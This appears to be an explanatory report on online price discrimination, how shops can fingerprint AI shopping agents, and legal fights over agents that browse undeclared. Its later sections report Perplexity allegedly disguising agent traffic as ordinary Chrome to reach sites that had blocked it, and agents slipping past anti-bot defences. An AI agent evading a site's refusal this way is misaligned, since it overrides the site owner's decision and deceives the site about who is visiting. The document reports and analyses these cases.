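In economics, the term "price discrimination" doesn't imply wrongdoing. Most shoppers accept some forms of it, such as student discounts and coupons, and Hannak and colleagues note that the practice is generally legal in the United States.

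A shop can do either by checking the visitor's user-agent string, the rough location of their network address, or a cookie that links the visit to earlier clicks and purchases. A price discrimination rule is like the rule that charged agent.example $230, except that it uses a device or region instead of the verified domain.

A steering rule changes the ranking instead. Suppose the shop gives each suitcase a relevance score and lists the highest first. The $200 suitcase scores 80 and the $350 one scores 75. If the shop adds one point per $20 of price for Mac users, the scores become 90 and 92.5, and the $350 suitcase moves to the top.

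### Early reports and studies

According to The Conversation's *Buyer beware*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the office supplier Staples charged customers different prices depending on their location, and that the travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels. Orbitz did this only for some destinations, didn't change the price of any room, and stopped after a month.

The same year, Mikians and colleagues published one of the first academic studies of the subject, in which they used invented user profiles to look for both practices on many sites. For their follow-up, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), they asked ordinary shoppers to flag suspicious products and help collect the prices. They found price differences at both well-known and obscure shops that persisted over time and across locations.

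Most of the differences in these two studies depended on the visitor's location, which makes them hard to interpret because a shop may charge more in one region to cover local taxes or delivery costs. Hannak and colleagues also objected that neither study sent duplicate requests, which would have shown how much prices varied by chance.

### Two identical requests and a different one

Suppose a researcher suspects the suitcase shop overcharges iPhone users. She requests the page once as desktop Chrome and once as an iPhone, and sees $200 on the first request and $210 on the second. The shop may be charging iPhone users more, but it may also have changed its price between the two requests. The requests may have reached different data centres, one with an outdated price, or the $210 may include delivery. The shop may be running an A/B test, in which it randomly shows visitors different versions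 of a page to see which sells more.

Hannak and colleagues dealt with this by adding a third request, a control identical to one of the other two. For the suitcase, the test would go like this:

1. The researcher sends three requests at the same moment, two as desktop Chrome and one as an iPhone. A change in stock or price then affects all three.
2. She sends them from neighbouring network addresses and directs them to the same data centre.
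3. She compares prices before tax and delivery.
4. She counts how often the two desktop requests get different prices. They are identical, so any disagreement is noise.
5. She counts how often the iPhone gets a different price from the desktop. If this happens more often than the noise explains, the device is probably the reason.

A single round proves little, so she repeats the test many times. The table gives the results to expect from 100 rounds if every request starts without cookies:

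| What the shop does | Desktop requests disagree | Desktop and iPhone disagree | Average desktop price | Average iPhone price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone $200 | Never | Never | $200 | $200 |
| Charges a random half of all visitors $210 | About 50 times | About 50 times | $205 | $205 |
| Charges only iPhone users $210 | Never | 100 times | $200 | $210 |
| Charges all iPhone users and a random half of desktop users $210 | About 50 times | About 50 times | $205 | $210 |

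Without the control, the researcher would mistake the random test in the second row for discrimination about half the time. She also has to compare average prices, because disagreements in the last row are as frequent as in the second, but iPhone users pay $5 more on average.

The method measures how often prices differ because of the device. It can't show whether any particular $210 price was deliberate.

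On the travel site Expedia, the control's results never matched its twin's. Instead, each matched the results of apparently unrelated test visitors, and kept doing so for days. Hannak and colleagues suspected that Expedia was using cookies to sort visitors into random groups, so they tested a visitor that deleted its cookies after every request. Its results matched one group 62% of the time, a second group 21% and a third 9%. Two of the three groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. Expedia was therefore steering some customers, but it chose them at random. Without the control, a researcher comparing two browsers could easily have attributed the difference to the browser. The company confirmed that it ran extensive A/B tests.

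### What the 2014 tests found

Hannak and colleagues tested ten general retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They first paid 300 people a dollar each to run a set of searches through the researchers' server. Whenever a person searched, the server sent two copies of the search at the same moment from the same address, without the person's cookies. The researchers measured noise by comparing the results of the two copies with each other, then compared the person's results with those of one copy.

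The study found evidence of price discrimination or steering at four of the retailers and five of the travel sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some differences were large. One person saw a hotel at $633 while two copies of the same search returned $565. The experiment couldn't identify the cause of such differences because participants had different browsers, cookies and shopping histories.

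The researchers therefore created their own test visitors and changed one thing at a time. Most of these tests found nothing, including every test of rental cars. The exceptions were:

| Site | What made the difference | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels had member prices, which were $12 lower on average |
| Travelocity | Using Safari on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper, with no label to say so |
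| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | More expensive products appeared, and Android users also got slightly different prices on about 6% of items |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | The visitor's random group | Some groups saw more expensive hotels first |
| Priceline | Earlier clicks and bookings | Hotels appeared in a different order, unrelated to price |

iPhone users saw lower prices at Travelocity but more expensive products at Home Depot. Home Depot's price differences for Android users averaged only 41 cents and may have been a side effect of running separate mobile and desktop sites.

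These results are more than twelve years old, and the companies may have changed their systems many times since. The tests could also miss discrimination based on traits that the researchers didn't vary. The tests didn't cover airline tickets, partly because an earlier study of 25 major airlines had found no evidence of price discrimination.

### How sites treat Tor users

The Tor network hides its users' IP addresses by sending their traffic through three computers run by volunteers. A website sees only the address of the last one, called the exit node. Lists of exit nodes are public, so a site can recognise Tor users much as it can recognise an agent from its operator's published IP range.

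For *Do You See What I See?* (2016), Khattak, Fifield and colleagues requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular sites through Tor and through ordinary connections, and found that at least 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor users. They also tried to contact web servers across the internet and estimated that at least 1.3 million addresses refused connections from Tor but accepted ordinary ones. Because servers sometimes go offline and networks lose messages, they repeated these scans at different times and from several places before counting a failure as a block.

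Some sites blocked Tor deliberately. Others had automatic defences that responded to one abusive user by blocking everyone on the same exit node, just as one card tester at agent.example can get the whole service suspended. The researchers' summary on Bentham's Gaze, *"Do you see what I see?" ask Tor users*, adds that Cloudflare and Akamai stood out among the services that blocked Tor, which spread the blocking across their customers' sites.

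A later student thesis, *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, used broader measures and also looked at three more pages on each site. It found discrimination against Tor users on 31.7% of the 1,000 most popular sites, with shopping and banking sites among the worst. Some sites sent Tor users old or different versions of pages, but neither study compared prices.

### Surveillance pricing from 2024 to 2026

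In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to study "surveillance pricing", its term for using personal data to set individual prices. It ordered eight companies that supply pricing technology to explain their methods. In January 2025 it reported that these suppliers could draw on a customer's precise location, browser history and mouse movements, and had worked with at least 250 clients (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*). Some tools could estimate whether a customer was sensitive to price or likely to buy on impulse, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*. The findings did not show how often shops used the tools to charge people different prices.

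The best-known recent test of actual prices involved Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) describes how Consumer Reports and two other groups recruited 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time, then analysed 193 of the results. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with differences of up to 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

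The volunteers shopped at the same time, so ordinary price changes can't explain much of this. But the results don't show that Instacart used personal data. The company said it had assigned customers to price groups at random, which would make this a case like the second row of the suitcase table. The study could have checked this by having each volunteer shop through two matching new accounts. If prices differed between matching accounts as often as between different people's accounts, random assignment would be the likelier explanation.

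Instacart has since stopped the tests. Groundwork Collaborative, one of the groups behind the investigation, attributes the decision to public anger in its statement *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026), and mentions that the FTC opened a probe of Instacart.

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on personalized pricing in general. Businesses would have to disclose clearly that a price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data involved, if customers reasonably expect the price not to depend on their personal data. The FTC says it has no power to ban the practice outright. As PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing* points out, the document announces how the agency intends to enforce the existing law against unfair and deceptive practices, and doesn't create a rule.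 Public comments closed on September 18, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

On October 28, the agency also began asking sellers themselves, ordering Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they set prices. James notes that this is a market study, not an accusation. There are no findings yet. The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to respond, so most answers should be due around mid-December.

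The House Oversight Committee (2026) is also conducting an inquiry and asked the FTC for a briefing in September. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes aggressive enforcement in New Jersey, Maryland, Connecticut and New York. New York's 2025 disclosure law requires a notice with prices that an algorithm set using a customer's personal data.

### Whether an agent would pay more or less

An agent's signature is a clearer signal than a device type, but the suitcase shop still has to guess how much the user is willing to pay, based on the kind of people who use agents.

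A person who sends an agent to buy a suitcase may have already decided to buy one and value convenience over saving a few dollars. But agents might instead be more price-sensitive than people, because software can easily check 20 shops. Southern reported traffic data showing far more agent requests for product and search pages than for checkout. This is consistent with agents comparing shops, though people also look at more products than they buy.

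The earlier calculation of when altering a page is profitable left out the sales the shop might lose by charging $230. If the suitcase costs the shop $150, the shop earns $50 per sale at $200 and $80 at $230, so the higher price is more profitable only if the shop keeps more than 62.5% of its buyers. At a discounted price of $185 it earns $35 per sale, so it needs more than about 1.43 times as many buyers to do better than at $200.

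Here is how that might work out for 100 visits by each kind of agent, with invented sales figures:

| Price | Sales to agents that rarely compare | Profit | Sales to agents that compare widely | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185 | 11 | $385 | 18 | $630 |
| $200 | 10 | $500 | 10 | $500 |
| $230 | 8 | $640 | 2 | $160 |

The shop would overcharge agents that buy from the first shop they visit and offer a discount to agents that compare prices. It could learn which kind agent.example runs by trying different prices on agent.example's visits and counting the sales. An operator that declares its agents might therefore gain if they compare prices, but would expose its users to higher prices if the agents don't.

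Steering might affect agents differently from people. An agent that reads every result and picks the cheapest suitable suitcase will make the same choice whatever order the shop lists them in. But an agent can miss the cheapest suitcases if it reads only the first page, or if the shop leaves them out of the results.

The FTC's proposal may not fully cover prices like these. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) says the proposal concerns prices specific to a consumer, set from personal data or from inferences such as the "likelihood of comparison shopping". A shop would make the same inference about an agent. But a shop that charges all of agent.example's users $230 could argue that the price isn't specific to anyone and that an operator's name isn't personal data. Even if the shop posted a notice, the user would find out only if the agent passed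 it on.

An agent can also get a different price without the shop singling out agents. If it shops without logging in, it misses its user's member discount. If it runs in a data centre in another state, it may get that state's prices, and if it uses a desktop browser, it misses a discount for phones. A fair comparison of prices for agents and people would have to match login status, location and device, and include a duplicate request to measure how much prices vary by chance.

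Hannak and colleagues came close to such a comparison, though they weren't testing for automation. They used PhantomJS, an automated browser, to repeat each person's searches without cookies. On every site where more than 0.5% of prices differed, people got higher prices on average than the automated browser. The missing cookies or the type of browser could explain the gap, but the result runs against the assumption that a shop able to tell software from people will always charge the software more.

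## How recognisable undeclared agents already are

An agent that doesn't declare itself still has a fingerprint, a set of technical and behavioural traits by which a site can recognise it. In laboratory studies from 2026, researchers recognised nearly all the browsing agents they tested. But the studies included too few people to measure how often a shop would mistake a human customer for an agent, which is what a shop most needs to know if it overcharges agents.

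### What a shop can observe, and when

When an undeclared agent opens the suitcase page, the shop can observe its traits in this order:

| Trait | When the shop can observe it | What might give an agent away |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | When the agent connects | The address belongs to a data centre |
| TLS handshake | While the two sides set up encryption | The agent supports an unusual list of encryption methods |
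| HTTP headers | When the request arrives | The headers contradict each other |
| Browser properties | Once a page containing a script has loaded | The screen, fonts and processor match a cloud company's standard machine |
| Behaviour | Once the visitor starts using the page | Text appears instantly and the pointer jumps from button to button |

A client starts the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection, with an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list depends on the client's software. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that sites can compare. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) visited their own test sites with six agents, six older automation tools and two ordinary browsers, and recorded 21 different codes. ChatGPT agent had a code of its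 own, but Claude for Chrome produced the same three codes as a person using the same version of Chrome.

Small mistakes in headers can reveal an agent. Browsers add headers that describe what each requested file is for, such as showing a picture on a page. *Whose Agent Are You?*, a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found combinations of these headers that no real browser would produce in 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent. Four other agents included the name "HeadlessChrome", a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, in all or nearly all of their requests, so a shop could detect them with a simple text search.

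The shop has to send a page with a script to read the browser's screen, font, time zone and hardware properties. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that ChatGPT agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. FP-Agent, the study by Wang and colleagues, also found that it listed only one font, Calibri. Few home computers would have this combination of properties.

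Behaviour is the last signal the shop gets, because a visitor can't type, scroll or move a pointer on a page that hasn't loaded. To quote $230 on the first page it sends, the shop has to decide from the address, the handshake and the headers. It could send a brief checking page, as some anti-bot services do, and read the browser's properties before showing the suitcase. But the visitor would have done almost nothing by then, so the shop would still know little about its behaviour.

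The shop could also wait and alter a later page. But by then the agent may have recorded the $200 price, and a person mistaken for an agent halfway through a visit would see the price rise. Late recognition is more useful for altering something the visitor hasn't seen yet, such as the delivery charge or the order of search results. The shop might also remember an agent from an earlier visit, since Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT agent and two other agents kept cookies between sessions.

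Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, sent several kinds of automated browser to 2,000 popular live sites between July and October 2026. The sites refused every kind at similar rates on the landing page, but refused standard automated browsers more often on later pages. The researchers traced the increase mainly to the automation software rather than to pointer movement, so these sites may rely less on behaviour than the laboratory studies do.

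Fetchers, which request a page to answer a user's question, may leave no behavioural traces. Fayolle and colleagues excluded the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants from their tests because these typically download a page without running its scripts. They considered such visitors trivial to detect.

### FP-Agent's seven agents

In FP-Agent, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran each of seven agents 1,000 times on a test site, dividing the runs among booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum discussion. The agents were ChatGPT agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet (Perplexity's browser), Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students also did each task three times on their own computers.

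The researchers then trained a classifier to name the visitor, choosing among the seven agents and "human". They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of a group's members that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, giving more weight to the lower of the two. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72. Averaged across the kinds of visitor, FP-Agent scored 0.82 using browser properties alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. With both, it made no mistakes on its test data.

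The agents' behaviour was easy to tell apart from the students'. Students took an average of 120 milliseconds between releasing one key and pressing the next. Every agent that typed letter by letter took less than 10 milliseconds, and several agents pasted their text or filled the field directly. All seven agents moved the pointer straight to what they clicked, while students left a continuous, curved trail. The agents also scrolled in separate jumps. Scrolling distance was a less reliable clue, since ChatGPT agent scrolled further at a time than the students.

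Browser properties did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. Browser Use and Claude also shared one on Windows. The classifier always labelled the shared Mac fingerprint "Atlas", the agent that had produced it most often in training. This lowered its F1 score, but it wouldn't matter to a shop that overcharges all agents equally. A classifier that scores 0.82 at naming the agent can therefore score much higher at separating agents from people.

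Wang and colleagues also tested whether Cloudflare would stop the same agents. They turned on the two AI-bot controls in its free plan, but six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which was on its list of verified bots and so had probably identified itself. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid bot management, which may do better. Still, a small shop that relies on the free controls can recognise far fewer agents than the laboratory results suggest.

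### The Massachusetts study

The Massachusetts researchers published their study in June 2026 and have since updated it with newer models. They tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and agents built on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each agent made 30 visits to a seven-page site with a newsletter form and a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. For comparison, the study also included thirty people and three traditional crawlers.

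The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly, both with all the traits combined and with behaviour alone. With the handshake or the headers alone, it couldn't separate the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents well, and it never identified Gemini correctly. The researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers ran them in the same kind of browser.

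The classifier reached an F1 score above 60% after three requests. That is much better than guessing among so many kinds of visitor, but the classifier still makes many mistakes. The first three requests may all belong to one page, because a browser requests a page's pictures and scripts separately. By then the shop would already have sent that page's text, including any price in it.

The classifier's perfect score may reflect a quirk of this test. The Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their visits, and the classifier's behavioural data included which pages each visitor had opened. Learning that pattern wouldn't help other websites, such as a suitcase shop, recognise agents.

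The results from the three studies are as follows:

| Traits used | Wang and colleagues (F1) | *Whose Agent Are You?* (accuracy) | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 59.6% |
| TLS handshake | – | 76.7% | 45.4% |
| Address and handshake | – | – | 80.6% |
| HTTP headers | – | 82.0% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% | – |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – | 93.1% |
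| Behaviour | 0.999 | 100% | Not tested |
| All traits tested | 1.000 | 100% | 99.3% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because each study used different agents and a different set of possible answers. Fayolle and colleagues also counted some headers as browser properties. But they got their last figure without any typing, scrolling or pointer movements, so in their test a shop with a checking page could have recognised almost every visitor before showing a price.

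### Agents on a user's own computer

A cloud agent runs on machines its operator set up in bulk, so thousands of users' visits may share the same screen size, fonts and processor. Its requests also often come from a data centre. Zychlinski argues that agents have much more uniform fingerprints than people do, and this fairly describes cloud agents like ChatGPT agent and Manus.

It fits local agents less well. A visit from Claude for Chrome comes from the user's home IP address, with Chrome's normal handshake and the screen and fonts of the user's laptop. Two people's local agents may look as different as their computers do. When Fayolle and colleagues used only IP addresses and handshakes, their classifier identified cloud agents perfectly but confused local ones with each other.

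The owner uses the same laptop. If the shop adds the laptop's fingerprint to a list of agents, it will quote her $230 when she browses the site herself. To avoid this, the shop has to find traces of the agent, such as a browser setting that the agent changes or a pointer that jumps. If she starts a visit and then hands it over to the agent, the shop would have to notice the change partway through.

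Some local agents are still recognisable, however. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that browsers with built-in agents produced nearly three-quarters of the agent traffic the company recognised in April. In June, the company attributed 47.6% of the agent traffic it recognised to Comet alone. Comet runs on the user's computer and doesn't sign its requests, so the company probably recognises it by other traits. These shares count only the agents the company recognised, so they don't show how many it missed.

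Anti-bot defences do not always block recognisable agents. Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six of their agents apart from people, yet two local ones, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every anti-bot defence in the study when they used one particular model. Some tools offer "stealth" modes meant to hide automation, but these often made the tools easier to recognise.

### Would the results hold on a real site?

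The choice of computers may have made the classifiers look better than they are. In FP-Agent, the students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on three of the researchers' computers. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to recognise the researchers' Mac. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents might share fingerprints in practice. In the Massachusetts study, all 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed traits that could identify a particular computer or network, the handshake and header scores fell slightly, but the combined score stayed perfect.

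Fayolle and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the local agents and the human visits on the same two Linux computers. But they recorded only 40 human visits and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, so each test included about eight human visits.

When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. A classifier trained on agents filling in forms may misclassify an agent that is reading a discussion. Adding browser properties raised the score to at least 0.93, although those properties came from the same computers in all three tasks. FP-Agent's score levelled off after about a minute of activity when it used both behaviour and browser properties, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone.

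All three classifiers chose from a list of visitors they had already seen, but agents not on the list will also visit a shop. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Known By Their Actions* while trying to identify the AI model behind an agent. They had 14 models do research on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, using the same control software, and recorded each model's clicks, scrolling and timing. F1 scores ranged from 0.45 for the least recognisable model to 0.96 for the most recognisable. Random guessing would score about 0.07.

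The classifier did much worse with unfamiliar agents. When the researchers left one model out of the training data, the classifier was usually only moderately better than chance at recognising that model as new. When familiar models used different control software, its accuracy at naming them fell to near chance. A shop could retrain its classifier cheaply, but it would first need examples of the new agent. Signed visits could supply them, because the shop knows for certain which operator's agent is visiting.

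A shop that only wants to separate agents from people has an easier job, but a detector built for traditional bots may miss some agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to distinguish people from traditional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the detectors classed between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth caught them all. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every session.

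The telltale signs came from the software that Claude used to control the browser, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. Many agents use the same or similar software, so a detector might recognise some that it wasn't trained on. However, Choudhary and colleagues tested only one agent, and their human data came from people doing a different task, solving CAPTCHAs. To check whether the detectors were just telling the tasks apart, they removed clues such as typing speed, and the detectors still identified every agent session.

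An agent's browser fingerprint can also change. ChatGPT agent produced several while Wang and colleagues were studying it, probably because OpenAI had updated it. Future agents may also behave more like people. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), a test site did not flag a purpose-built agent in any of 12 sessions, though that is too few to show how the agent would fare against other checks.

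### Mistaking customers for agents

Even an accurate detector can have low precision if agents are rare, because a small error rate among a large number of people produces many mistakes. Let *a* be the share of visits that come from agents, *r* the share of agents that the detector catches, and *f* the share of people it mistakes for agents. Then:

precision = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose the suitcase shop gets 100,000 visits, 5% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of those agents. As in the earlier example, the shop gains an average of $2 when an agent sees the $230 price and loses $50 when a person does, so it needs a precision above 96.2%. The result depends on how many people the detector misclassifies:

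| | 1% of people misclassified | 0.1% of people misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that see $230 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| People who see $230 | 950 | 95 |
| Precision | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Gain from agents | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| Loss from people | $47,500 | $4,750 |
| Overall result | $38,000 loss | $4,750 profit |

A detector that is right about 99% of customers would cost this shop $38,000. To break even, the shop can misclassify at most 0.2% of people.

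None of the studies shows that a detector can meet this limit. If a detector makes no mistakes with *n* people, statisticians can usually say only that its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. FP-Agent's test data included about 109 records of human visits, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. The shop would need to test a detector on about 1,500 people without a mistake to be confident that its error rate is below 0.2%. Many of the 109 records also came from the same students, which makes them weaker evidence than visits by 109 different people.

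*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* gives a measured error rate for a different set of checks, which wrongly flagged 2.58% of FP-Agent's human records. The next table shows the precision at that rate and at the two rates from the example, assuming that the detector still catches 95% of agents:

| Share of visits from agents | 2.58% of people misclassified | 1% misclassified | 0.1% misclassified | Break-even error rate |
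|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 0.95% |

For many sites, 5% is probably too high. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports HUMAN Security's finding that agents operating browsers produced about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, and AI-driven traffic was only part of the total. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes a company executive who put agents at "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed, which seems a looser figure. But this traffic has been growing very quickly, and the table shows that a shop's precision rises as agents become more common, even if its detector doesn't improve.

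The limit also depends on what the shop changes. If it hides instructions in a page that looks normal to people, and each mistake costs only $1, it can misclassify up to 10% of people when agents make 5% of visits. The famous retailer that would lose $5,000 per mistake could misclassify only one person in 50,000, so the retailer would be much safer waiting for agents that sign their requests.

A shop could make money by targeting only agents with obvious traits, such as a data-centre address together with ChatGPT agent's unusual screen and processor. If a strict rule like this caught 20% of agents and mistook only one person in 10,000 for an agent, its precision would be 99.1%, and the shop would make about $1,500 from the same 100,000 visits. If the shop sent a checking page first, it could apply the rule before the agent had clicked on anything. Shops can therefore already target cloud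 agents with distinctive machines, even when those agents don't declare themselves. Agents on their users' own computers are harder to target this way, because the shop may have to watch them use a page before it can tell them from their owners.

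## The case for agents that browse as ordinary browsers

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its online shop a few weeks before TechCrunch's October 2026 article *The next hurdle for AI agents: getting websites to let them in*. An agent likely to be blocked can browse as an ordinary browser would, without declaring that it is an agent. Supporters of this approach argue that an agent should see what its user would see, that sites refuse agents that declare themselves, and that companies can use declarations to shut out rivals. Without a declaration, a site also loses the easiest way to pick out agents and serve them altered content.

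### Blocked consumer agents

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who had sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the terms they had agreed to.

In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can't see passwords or payment methods.

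Amazon's spokesperson said that apps like Muse should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Muse could operate openly by identifying itself, and Meta did begin signing some of its requests about three weeks later. But if Amazon doesn't want to take part, Muse can respect that decision only by staying away, so a signature would probably not have got it into Amazon's store. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, although both companies already sign some of their agents' requests.

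Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies have begun work on a joint standard. It may give agents an agreed way to access shops that adopt it, but it can't help at shops that want no outside agents.

Before Muse, geotho (2024) made the same complaint in *Don't block AI agents*, writing that agents had to pose as people because sites blocked them, and that the usual reasons for blocking bots no longer applied. Older bots had no money to spend and ignored advertisements, but an agent can react to an advertisement and may remember it for longer than a person would.

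How much an agent gains by not declaring itself is less certain. Nearly a fifth of the merchants in the survey described earlier turned away declared research clients, but the researchers sent no undeclared ones for comparison.

### Seeing what the user would see

Perplexity has argued in court that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). If a woman may open a suitcase shop's page herself and see a $200 price, her software should be able to open the page for her and see the same price.

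The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity, as did Mozilla and three other organisations. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) compares agents with password managers and screen readers, which also change how a person uses a website. The EFF argues that if sites could forbid any tool they disliked, they could forbid these too.

Researchers have a related reason to look like customers. In 2016, ProPublica journalists wrote a program that simulated an Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it a different ranking. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes automated collection as a way to reveal what platforms choose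 to show their users. Daniel Gillmor made the same point at the IETF with his Consumer Reports example.

Amazon replies that an agent does more than a browser, which only displays pages. It also told Business Insider that agents bypass its shop's personalisation, so customers see products chosen without regard to their history. The second objection is fair, because what a user would see herself depends on her account, location and device. An agent running in her own browser shares these, but one in a distant data centre may not, whether or not it identifies itself as an agent.

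The argument also supports equal treatment better than it supports concealment. If the suitcase shop should offer this customer the $200 price, it should offer her declared agent the same price. Concealment appeals to people who don't trust the shop to do so.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits to sites that had refused its declared bots. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to ask all bots to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers.

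According to Cloudflare, Perplexity obtained the content through requests labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, sent from addresses Perplexity had not published. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across its network, in addition to 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. ChatGPT stopped making requests when Cloudflare's test sites refused it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

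Perplexity answered that it was fetching pages because users had asked about them, which it considered different from crawling the web to build a database. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from another company, Browserbase, for Perplexity's own, and that it used Browserbase's cloud browsers for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed Cloudflare's post as a sales pitch.

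If Perplexity's figure is right, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to it. Cloudflare's estimate would then be badly wrong, but that wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe sites that had blocked it. Cloudflare's test is better evidence than its traffic count, because Cloudflare controlled the sites and knew who was asking. Perplexity's distinction between fetching and crawling gives it a reason to ignore robots.txt, which many people regard as meant for crawlers, but the test sites had also blocked Perplexity's fetcher by name.

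According to PPC Land, Reddit set a similar trap by publishing a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Perplexity was repeating the post's contents within hours. This is weaker evidence of disguised visits, because Perplexity could have taken the text from Google's search results without visiting Reddit.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose built-in Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as ordinary Chrome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

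Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against breaking into computers. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The courts have ruled four times on whether to bar Comet's agent while the case continues:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
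| March 9 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's shop |
| Mid-March | Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals | Put that order on hold during the appeal |
| August 4 | Ninth Circuit | Set the order aside and returned the case to the district court |
| September 10 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's renewed attempt to keep Comet's agent out |

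Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reported the first order, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's Really at the Keyboard* that the order never took effect because of the pause.

The August ruling depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains in detail:

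1. A user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on her computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for what to do next on the page.

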